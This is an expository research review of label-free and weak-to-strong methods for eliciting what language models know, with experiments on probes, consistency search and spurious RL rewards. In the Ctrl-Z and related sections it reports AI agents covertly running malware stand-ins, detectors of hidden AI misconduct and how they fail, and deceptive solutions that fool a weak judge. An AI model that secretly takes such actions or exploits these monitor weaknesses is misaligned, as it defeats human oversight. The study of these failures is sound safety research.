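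To see the size of the problem, suppose that along one direction in the activations every true text sits at +1 and every false text at −1. A correct claim then has its Yes version at +1 and its No version at −1, and an incorrect claim has the reverse. The table shows these positions after normalization. Its last column gives the variance of the difference between the two versions, and PCA picks the direction where this variance is largest.

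| Share of correct claims | Correct claim (Yes, No) | Incorrect claim (Yes, No) | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 4 |
| 90% | +0.2, −0.2 | −1.8, +1.8 | 1.44 |
| 99% | +0.02, −0.02 | −1.98, +1.98 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0, 0 | none | 0 |

When 99% of the claims are correct, the variance along the truth direction is a twenty-fifth of what it was in the balanced set, so PCA will pick out any distracting feature with more variance. At 100%, the truth direction has no variance, so PCA can't find it. The variance shrinks in the same way when nearly all the claims are incorrect.

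The experiment on GSM8K confirmed only half of this prediction. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and each time measured how well a method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected, but when every training solution was incorrect, the two methods did at least as well as with a balanced set.

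The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more than correct ones in how false they look to the model, because some contain obvious blunders and others subtle slips. The researchers also used the test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", so the success wasn't entirely label-free.

Malicious commands were harder. The Ctrl-Z data came from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini either did an ordinary system administration task or secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Each example is a sequence of ten commands. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe and measured AUROC.

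According to Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, label-free methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced training data, because of other salient features such as length. Performance often fell further with unbalanced data. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe fitted to number comparisons scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That probe doesn't use the Ctrl-Z training set, so the set's balance can't affect it. It scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

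The Ctrl-Z scores may also overstate how well any method detects malice. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, because the earlier study replaced commands that looked suspicious. None of the malicious sequences contained such a replacement. A method that picked up on the weaker model's style could therefore mark many sequences as safe without assessing what they do.

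### Questions without a right answer

A good method would be confident about mathematics it can check and unsure about questions that have no correct answer or are beyond the model. To test this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that can't be objectively right or wrong, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones and middling scores for the political claims.

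They measured this with the relative confidence on mathematics:

R = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on politics, and μ is the average of each. R approaches 1 when the politics scores cluster near the average GSM8K score. It is 0.5 when both sets of scores have the same distribution. It falls towards 0 when the politics scores vary far more than the GSM8K scores, or when the method scores one subject higher overall than the other.

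Every label-free and easy-to-hard method had an R below 0.6, including some whose AUROC on the mathematics was above 0.8. If the two averages are equal, an R of 0.6 means that the scores on political topics such as gun rights spread about 82% as widely as the scores on mathematics.

CCS and bootstrapped prompting failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by subject, so its probe mostly detected whether a text was about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the subjects made this error easy. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapping risks this kind of error because a slight bias in the first round can grow into a rule. A method that rewards coherence might well have settled on the same rule, since it is easy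 to apply consistently.

Whether overconfidence matters depends on how the model is used. One participant in the ICM discussion argued that developers don't trust a model's stated probabilities anyway, and instead choose a cut-off that keeps measured false alarms at a tolerable level. But measuring false alarms takes labelled examples, which someone using a label-free method may not have.

### Attempted remedies

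Canavan and colleagues had two hopes. One was that a small number of reliable labels from an easy task could steer a label-free method away from the wrong concept. The other was that, among many different probes, at least one would have found the truth. They tried several versions:

- **Labels added to CCS.** They fitted one probe to both objectives at once, the CCS loss on the hard task and ordinary supervised training on the number comparisons. On LIAR this probe still followed political leaning.
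- **Voting by consensus.** They took 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, and added them up one at a time. A probe counted positively if it agreed with the running total on more than half the examples, and with its sign reversed otherwise.
- **Voting weighted by easy labels.** They weighted each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. The weighting is steep, so that a probe scoring 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one scoring 0.6.

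Combinations of PCA probes avoided detecting political leaning on LIAR, the clearest success of either hope, but failed on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a PCA combination weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematical solutions less well. A consensus of probes will also detect political leaning if most of the probes do.

Adding an unsupervised objective to the labels from easy number comparisons seems to have hurt performance on Ctrl-Z. With almost entirely safe training data, the probe fitted to those comparisons alone scored an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger Llama, while no method that also used an unsupervised objective on the Ctrl-Z examples exceeded 0.75.

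Easy labels also have limits. In early tests on GSM8K with cues, using more easy datasets gave about the same performance as using the number comparisons. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post about simple elicitation methods wrote that training on easy data doesn't work that well when it differs enough from the hard data.

Cluster normalization had helped CCS when Alice stated an opinion about a film review, but neither CCS nor PCA improved appreciably when Canavan and colleagues applied it to GSM8K with the professor's answer in the prompt. Scaling the probes so that each had equal influence when combined made accuracy worse.

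Canavan and colleagues suggest another remedy for unbalanced data but didn't try it. A rough classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, could label the training set first, and the experimenter could then draw equal numbers of examples from each predicted class. Suppose 10 of 1,000 command sequences are malicious, and the rough classifier flags 7 of them along with 99 safe ones. Fewer than 7% of the 106 flagged sequences are malicious, so drawing half the training set from them and half from the rest raises the share of malicious examples from 1% to only about 3.5%. They add that a salient distraction could also mislead the rough classifier.

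The most successful remedy in these studies used true answers from the task itself. Mahbub and colleagues fixed four well-chosen survey answers at their true values for each of Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, and accuracy improved for all three.

### Failures that nobody can see

Wen and colleagues had the answers for the poems, so they could tell that ICM had failed, but people who need a label-free method usually lack them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A detector that had learned to flag long or strangely worded actions would still return a list of suspects, and nobody could check the list well enough to see what was wrong.

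The method's own signals don't help much in detecting failure. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature can reach the best possible CCS loss, so a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth. In Zero-to-Strong, the model's confidence kept rising or levelled off in rounds when the accuracy of its selected examples fell.

ICM's score can be misleading too. When Mahbub and colleagues fixed the four survey answers for Nigeria, accuracy rose sharply but the coherence score fell. We should expect the score to fall, because fixing some labels leaves the search fewer sets to choose from. But this means that without the survey answers, ICM produced a set of labels that was more coherent and much less accurate, so anyone choosing between the two sets by score would have kept the worse one.

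Agreement between methods isn't a safe check either. On LIAR, several kinds of prompts and probes all gave answers that followed political leaning, so someone who compared three of them might have been reassured by their agreement.

A more promising check is to ask what rule the labels follow. The reader who reimplemented ICM asked the system to explain its labelling every 100 calls. On a set of everyday dilemmas, the reader thought the system had found something like a PCA direction, which captures a major source of variation in the data. If accurate, such an explanation could reveal that a model was sorting claims by politics. Wen and colleagues think people must still check, perhaps with AI assistance, whether a model interprets a written principle as intended.

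Testing a method on benchmarks first doesn't remove the problem. People come to trust a method because it works on GSM8K or Alpaca, which have answers, and then apply it to data that may have the features those benchmarks lack. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on datasets built to include these features, but they warn that a method could pass on their own datasets and still fail on a real task for a reason nobody anticipated.

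### Would weak labels have prevented these failures?

Canavan and colleagues' datasets show that a model's prior can pick the wrong concept, but not whether a weaker supervisor would have corrected it, because the study tested no weak-to-strong or fine-tuning methods. It didn't test ICM either.

Weak labels should help when the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the distraction. The professor's answers on GSM8K were random, so even a mediocre supervisor that hadn't seen them would favour the correct solutions over the professor's. On LIAR, weak labels could instead favour the distraction. If a supervisor's labels matched the facts on 60% of statements but its political sympathies on 75%, a student would fit them better by learning the politics than by learning the facts. People who label political claims may well have biases like this, and a small model might be misled by the same wording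 as the larger one.

Methods that combine weak labels with the student's own answers could have trouble too. The confidence loss from the original weak-to-strong experiments gives most of the weight to the student's own answer once training is under way. If the student starts out judging statements by their politics, this loss would strengthen the habit unless the weak labels corrected it early. Canavan and colleagues note that such losses resemble the unsupervised methods they tested.

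Weak labels alone are unlikely to fix overconfidence. One participant in the ICM discussion had tried ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels for reward modelling and found the model's confidence poorly calibrated, meaning that it didn't match how often the model was right. The report was informal and included no figures.

Even golden labels have limits when the data is unbalanced. If every training sequence is safe, every correct label is "safe", so no supervisor can show the student what malice looks like. The probe fitted to number comparisons did best on Ctrl-Z because its labels came from a task with examples of both classes. A person who can't judge the hard cases can still supply labels like these, or mark a political claim as having no right answer.

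Canavan and colleagues have released their code and data. Comparing Llama fine-tuned on a smaller model's labels for LIAR with Llama fine-tuned on its own zero-shot answers would show whether the weak labels make its answers follow the facts instead of politics.

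## How much information weak labels add

Even without that comparison, arithmetic limits how much a weak supervisor's labels can tell a student.

### Counting bits

The information in a label is the uncertainty it removes, measured in bits. A correct label on a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the labeller is right 70% of the time and its errors fall at random on both kinds of question, each label carries only

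1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

A thousand such labels carry about 119 bits about the thousand answers.

Suppose a student trained on these labels gets 90% of the same questions right. The same formula gives 0.53 bits per answer, or about 531 bits in total. The labels supplied at most 119 of those bits, so at least 412 came from the questions and from what the student learned in pretraining. Real gaps are smaller. On SciQ, GPT-2 scored 64.70% and the Qwen-14B student trained on its labels scored 77.90%. If the errors were random, that is roughly 0.06 bits per question for GPT-2 and 0.24 for the student.

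The student needs few bits to identify the task. Suppose the prior leaves eight equally likely concepts that the labels might be about. Choosing one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or at best 26 labels at 0.12 bits each. If each of the seven rival concepts agrees with the right one on half the questions, only 13 of the 26 labels help to rule out any given rival, and there is about a 6% chance that the rival fits those 13 better than the right concept does. With 100 labels, the chance that any of the seven ties with or beats the right concept is under 2%. Several thousand weak labels therefore contain far more information than the student needs to identify the task, as claim (a) requires.

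This arithmetic doesn't establish claim (b). A student that far outscores its supervisor must be relying on its prior, but it might not have used that prior as well without the labels. A few bits specifying a preference for poems about the sun turned a task on which the model could only guess into one it could solve.

### Where the count breaks

A real supervisor's errors follow patterns, though it is convenient to assume they are random. If the labels fit political leaning better than they fit the facts, more labels only make the student more confident in the wrong concept, because each new label is, on average, evidence for it.

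Patterns in a supervisor's errors can also make its labels more informative. If a supervisor is always right about biology and guesses about everything else, and 40% of the questions are about biology, its accuracy is 40% plus half of the other 60%, or 70% again. A student that can recognise biology questions gets 1 bit from each of those labels and nothing from the others. That averages 0.4 bits per label, more than three times the earlier figure for evenly spread errors. For a given accuracy, labels are least informative when errors are spread evenly. This is one reason to train on a supervisor's probabilities, as Burns and colleagues did, since the probabilities can indicate which labels to trust.

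The number of bits also isn't an exact measure of how much labels help in training. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) is about the trade-off between more labels and better ones. By the count above, one golden label carries about as much information as eight labels of 70% accuracy. That ratio holds only if the errors are random. If a supervisor is wrong about every question of a certain kind, more of its labels won't help with those questions, but a few golden labels might, as the four survey answers did for Nigeria.

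### What people still supply to label-free methods

A label-free method gets no information from the task's labels, but people give it information in other ways, including the wording of the prompt. This can be true even when the wording seems irrelevant. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 19.4% over its default prompt on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

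Deciding when to stop can matter as much. In an experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 GSM8K problems, then revised its answers for 40 rounds, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but finding that round required the correct answers.

| What people supply | Methods that use it | How much it can matter |
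|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Prompting, CCS, ICM | Attributing answers to a careful professor raised CCS from 0.66 to 0.76 on common claims |
| Contrast pairs | CCS, PCA | Even random probes averaged 63.9% on them |
| Consistency groups | ICM, bootstrapping with enforced consistency | Without them, ICM usually gave every Alpaca statement the same label |
| Class balance | Calibrated prompts, CCS, prompts with equal numbers of True and False | Calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2% |
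| Choice of sign | CCS, PCA and other unsupervised probes | A score of 30% becomes 70% |
| Settings chosen with the test answers | The best layer for CCS, the best round of an iterative method | About 10 points in the 40-round experiment |

Some of these carry more information than weak labels. A prompt that names one of the eight concepts supplies 3 bits, as much as the 26 labels. The leaky TruthfulQA rule also supplied 3 bits for one set of four answers, because it left only 2 of the 16 possible labellings. That is 0.75 bits per answer, about six times as much as a 70%-accurate label supplies.

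People also choose the questions. Competing solutions to the same mathematics problems suggest that the task is to judge correctness, even before a prompt mentions it. Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments benefit from the same choices, so when ICM performs as well as golden labels, both results depend partly on the work that went into preparing the dataset.

### What a tie in accuracy hides

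Two students that each score 80% can disagree on as many as 40% of the questions. If one makes its own mistakes and the other repeats its supervisor's, they will behave differently on new data despite their equal scores. The experiments with perturbed labels support this, since two sets of equally accurate labels affected the model quite differently.

Weak supervision can also match golden labels when even perfect supervision adds little. This was the case with about 2,000 training examples, where ICM came close to golden labels. The simpler label-free methods fell behind once the training sets grew to 30,000.

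Benchmarks made of familiar questions also favour the model's prior, because of leakage into the pretraining data. On the hardest parts of RewardBench, ICM did worse than human labels for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Scores can be skewed when a model is the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models judge free-text answers from other models. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for the 7-billion-parameter model from its own family and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% against 41%). An Anthropic reward model judged the chat assistants in the ICM experiments, so a tie between them is weaker evidence than a tie on a test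 with an answer key.

### Controls that separate the readings

Four controls would make such ties easier to interpret:

- **Shuffled labels.** Reassign the weak labels among the questions at random and train on the result. If the student does as well as before, it needed only the list of permitted answers and their proportions.
- **Inverted labels.** Flip every weak label, as Jerry Wei's team did with the labels in prompts. Inverted labels carry as many bits as the originals, so only a student that ignores them should keep its accuracy.
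- **Item-level agreement.** Compare which questions each model gets wrong, as well as how many.
- **PGR from the label-free baseline.** Replace the supervisor's accuracy in the formula with the accuracy the strong model reaches without labels: (student − label-free) / (ceiling − label-free).

Item-level agreement needs a correction for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency:

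κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. The paper's version, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

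In a made-up example with 1,000 test questions, the supervisor gets 700 right and a student trained on golden labels gets 900 right. The table splits the other two students' correct answers by whether the supervisor was right.

| Student | Right where supervisor is right (700) | Right where supervisor is wrong (300) | Total right | κ with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 590 | 210 | 800 | 0.16 |
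| Trained on weak labels | 650 | 170 | 820 | 0.41 |

For the weakly trained student, both models are right on 650 questions and both are wrong on 130, so c_obs is 0.78. Independent models with the same accuracies would agree on 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.628 of the questions. That gives κ = 0.152 / 0.372 ≈ 0.41.

Weak supervision looks less successful when PGR is measured from the label-free baseline. The ordinary PGR is (82 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.6, but from the label-free baseline it is (82 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.2. The net gain was only 20 questions because the weak labels added 60 correct answers where the supervisor was right and removed 40 where it was wrong. So the labels conveyed information about particular answers, which claim (a) doesn't predict, but much of it was false.

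Suppose also that fine-tuning on shuffled labels gives 51% and fine-tuning on inverted labels gives 24%. These results show that the student follows its labels, and taken alone they would suggest that the labels were indispensable. But the label-free student reached 80% with only a prompt, so the controls have to be used together.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning allows an extreme version of the shuffled-label control. Usually, in mathematics, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with rules that gave less and less information about the right answer. The table shows how many points each rule added to the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

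| Reward of 1 for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong, chosen from the model's own most common answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about correctness, yet training on them produced about 74% of the gain from training on correct answers. Using the model's own majority answers, which also requires no labels, produced 93%. Someone who trained this model on a weak supervisor's rewards and reported a 21-point gain would probably have credited the supervisor.

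The result depends heavily on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the uninformative rewards, though not reliably with random ones. OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat with these rewards and improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. The researchers suspect that models in one family behave alike because they share similar pretraining data. Smaller models benefited less from spurious rewards, and the researchers conjecture that larger models retain more pretraining knowledge that this training can draw out.

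Uninformative rewards help less on harder and newer questions, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, random and deliberately wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 examination, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the uninformative rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

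The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include spurious rewards as a diagnostic control and test their methods on several model families. This advice would also suit weak-to-strong experiments, which rarely include such a control.

### Why noise improved the model

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, then makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move an answer's probability. Shao and colleagues show that, as a side effect, this rule can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are noise.

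One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing out its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. About 65% of its answers did this before training with uninformative rewards, and more than 90% did afterward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. If those rates had stayed fixed, going from 65% to 100% code would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half the gain from random rewards, so writing more code can't explain the whole gain unless the answers of each kind also improved.

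Other researchers suspect that the model memorised the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which also tried random and inverted rewards, attributes such unreliable results to test questions in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers responsible for recalling memorised answers, and treats as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. But a better reasoning habit would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this criterion assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used datasets that aren't among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. It describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible continuations.

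*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised the same Qwen model from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, a larger gain than the coin toss produced. The model seems to have had a good deal of ability that its default prompt did not elicit.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to test the prior. They worked with checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies its developers saved during training, and generated their own arithmetic problems, so gains on new problems can't come entirely from memorised answers. They trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from a little later, after the training text had switched to more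 selective, task-focused material.

| Who wrote the stored answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the difference must come from the model. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, while all 16 runs together gained about 72, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point. Picking the best of 16 runs requires the correct answers and can draw up to 4 bits of information from them. The runs with random rewards showed that the model could reach 80%, but not that anyone could get it there reliably without labels.

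In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed both the instruction and the question-and-answer layout, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction contained nothing about any particular answer, so this is strong evidence that naming the task can be enough for a model that is ready for it.

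Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely improved OLMo-2-7B. Later, correct rewards worked, but random ones stayed weak until the task-focused phase, when they could produce large gains. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a low zero-shot score is a poor guide to how much can be elicited.

### Supervisors that know something the student doesn't

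A weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong. Goel and colleagues tested whether students learn from such differences in 180 training runs, covering 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 datasets. Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisor's (p < 0.01). The researchers conclude that what the supervisor knows and the student doesn't is crucial to these gains, and that the ceiling for weak-to-strong training is higher than earlier estimates, because a student could in principle combine what both models know.

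Low error overlap and large gains could also occur together because the strong student hasn't yet understood the task. Such a student answers almost at random, so its errors overlap little with anyone's. It also has the most to gain from any training that makes the task clear, including training on its own bootstrapped labels. Comparing the supervisor with a student that has already had label-free elicitation would remove this possibility, since any remaining difference in errors would be more likely to reflect knowledge.

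Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, labels from a supervisor only slightly less capable than its student would add less information than the supervisor's accuracy suggests.

Which supervisor helps most also depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels they train on. Such a student copies only the part of the supervisor's errors that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

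They also construct a case in which no one can tell from unlabelled data whether a supervisor helps. Let u, z and v be independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor's label for each question is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
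| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

A student trained on this supervisor's labels does worse than the supervisor in one case and better in the other. The questions, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so they can't be told apart with any amount of unlabelled data. Choosing a supervisor this way has the same problem as CCS, which can't determine from unlabelled data which end of its direction means "true".

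A few golden labels can be enough to choose the best mix of supervisors. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unsettled, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, however large the student's representation is. They also prove that, in an idealised setting, weak supervisors plus a few golden labels can beat any method that uses those golden labels alone. This requires the golden labels to be few relative to the complexity of the task, and the best mix of supervisors to capture most of the signal. Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, so these results show what can happen but don't predict the outcome of any particular experiment.

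### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* measures the prior in the same unit as the labels, since a set of answers with a joint probability of 2⁻ᵏ under the model takes about k bits to describe. Suppose the model gives the right answers to 1,000 questions a geometric mean probability of 0.9. Those answers take about 152 bits to describe, compared with 1,000 for someone who knew nothing, so the prior already holds about 848 of the bits in a full set of golden labels. A weak label adds hardly anything if the model already gave that answer a high probability, so the 119 bits in the weak labels are an upper limit on what this student could learn from them.

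The learner in the paper's accuracy bound balances fit to N correct labels against description length by picking the answers with the highest value of

accuracy on the labelled questions − √((2k + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With few labels, the subtracted penalty dominates and the learner relies on its prior. The labels count for more as N grows.

The main theorem shows that the guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when k is measured with the prior closest to the process that generated the true answers. A pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that process. The theorem therefore gives a formal reason to rely heavily on the pretrained model.

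Qiu and his coauthors acknowledge the theorem's limits. It shows that their method maximises a lower bound on accuracy, which doesn't prove the method is best, since anyone can subtract something from a valid bound and optimise the result. The theorem applies to unlikely, very bad outcomes, and they ran no direct comparison with other kinds of penalty. The guarantee is also loose: for k = 152, the bound requires about 62,000 correct labels to ensure 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, although one correct label per question would answer them all.

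The theorem also doesn't cover ICM and bootstrapping, the methods that started this dispute, which use no labels and so optimise description length alone. The paper's conjecture is that these methods work because the pretrained model has already seen many examples resembling the task, so searching for coherent answers under that model should implicitly keep them accurate on those examples. The supporting argument relies on two approximations that the paper doesn't prove, and it requires the number of unlabelled questions to be in proportion to the number of relevant pretraining examples. When a task has few such examples, as with the survey answers for Nigeria, the conjecture gives little reason to expect success. The theorem also assumes correct labels, so it doesn't show what a systematically biased supervisor would contribute.

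A small experiment in the same paper suggests that how much information a weak model's judgement gives depends on how the experimenter reads it. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related, difficult mathematics problems, and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each one separately. When the researchers instead measured how much more probable the solutions in a group made one another, the honest ones scored higher. The paper calls these results preliminary.

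### Why more weak labels don't cure naive training

If labels mostly serve to pick out a concept, training on their content uses them inefficiently. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. It extends the theory that treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as plain and pirate styles. It assumes that the target behaviour uses the same concepts in different proportions, and that these proportions are not directly observed. The weak supervisor's outputs reflect the right proportions but express each concept imperfectly.

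An estimator is consistent if it converges on the right answer as data grows without limit. Somerstep and colleagues prove that naive training on weak labels isn't consistent here, because the supervisor's bias and the student's bias generally don't cancel.

Refinement, in which the strong model writes its own answers after seeing weakly labelled examples, has a subtler fault. The model sometimes infers the wrong concept from the examples. Suppose the target is always the pirate style and the model picks that style 90% of the time. The other 10% of the refined answers will be in the plain style, and a student trained on a million refined answers will learn the same mixture. Longer prompts can reduce the share of wrong inferences, but generating more answers won't.

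They propose a procedure that is consistent under their assumptions:

1. Work out the separate concepts from the strong model's own answers.
2. Work out the proportions of the concepts in the weakly labelled data.
3. Match each concept in the weak data to its nearest counterpart in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions from the weak data.

This is claim (a) written as an algorithm. The weak labels determine which concepts to use and how often, and the strong model supplies everything else. If there are two concepts and the target uses only one, the labels need to supply only one bit of information.

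The researchers tested a simple version on a pirate-style task, with GPT-4o-mini as the student and four small models as supervisors. They sorted the student's own answers into clusters, found the cluster closest to the weak answers, and fine-tuned the student on it. Naive training again reduced accuracy, and refinement transferred only part of the persona. Training on the chosen cluster did well on both accuracy and persona.

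The procedure depends on the strong model already producing the wanted behaviour some of the time, and on the clusters being distinct enough to match. Somerstep and colleagues call it idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where answers don't divide neatly into styles. It also can't teach the student anything only the supervisor knows, because the student's training data contains no text written by the supervisor.
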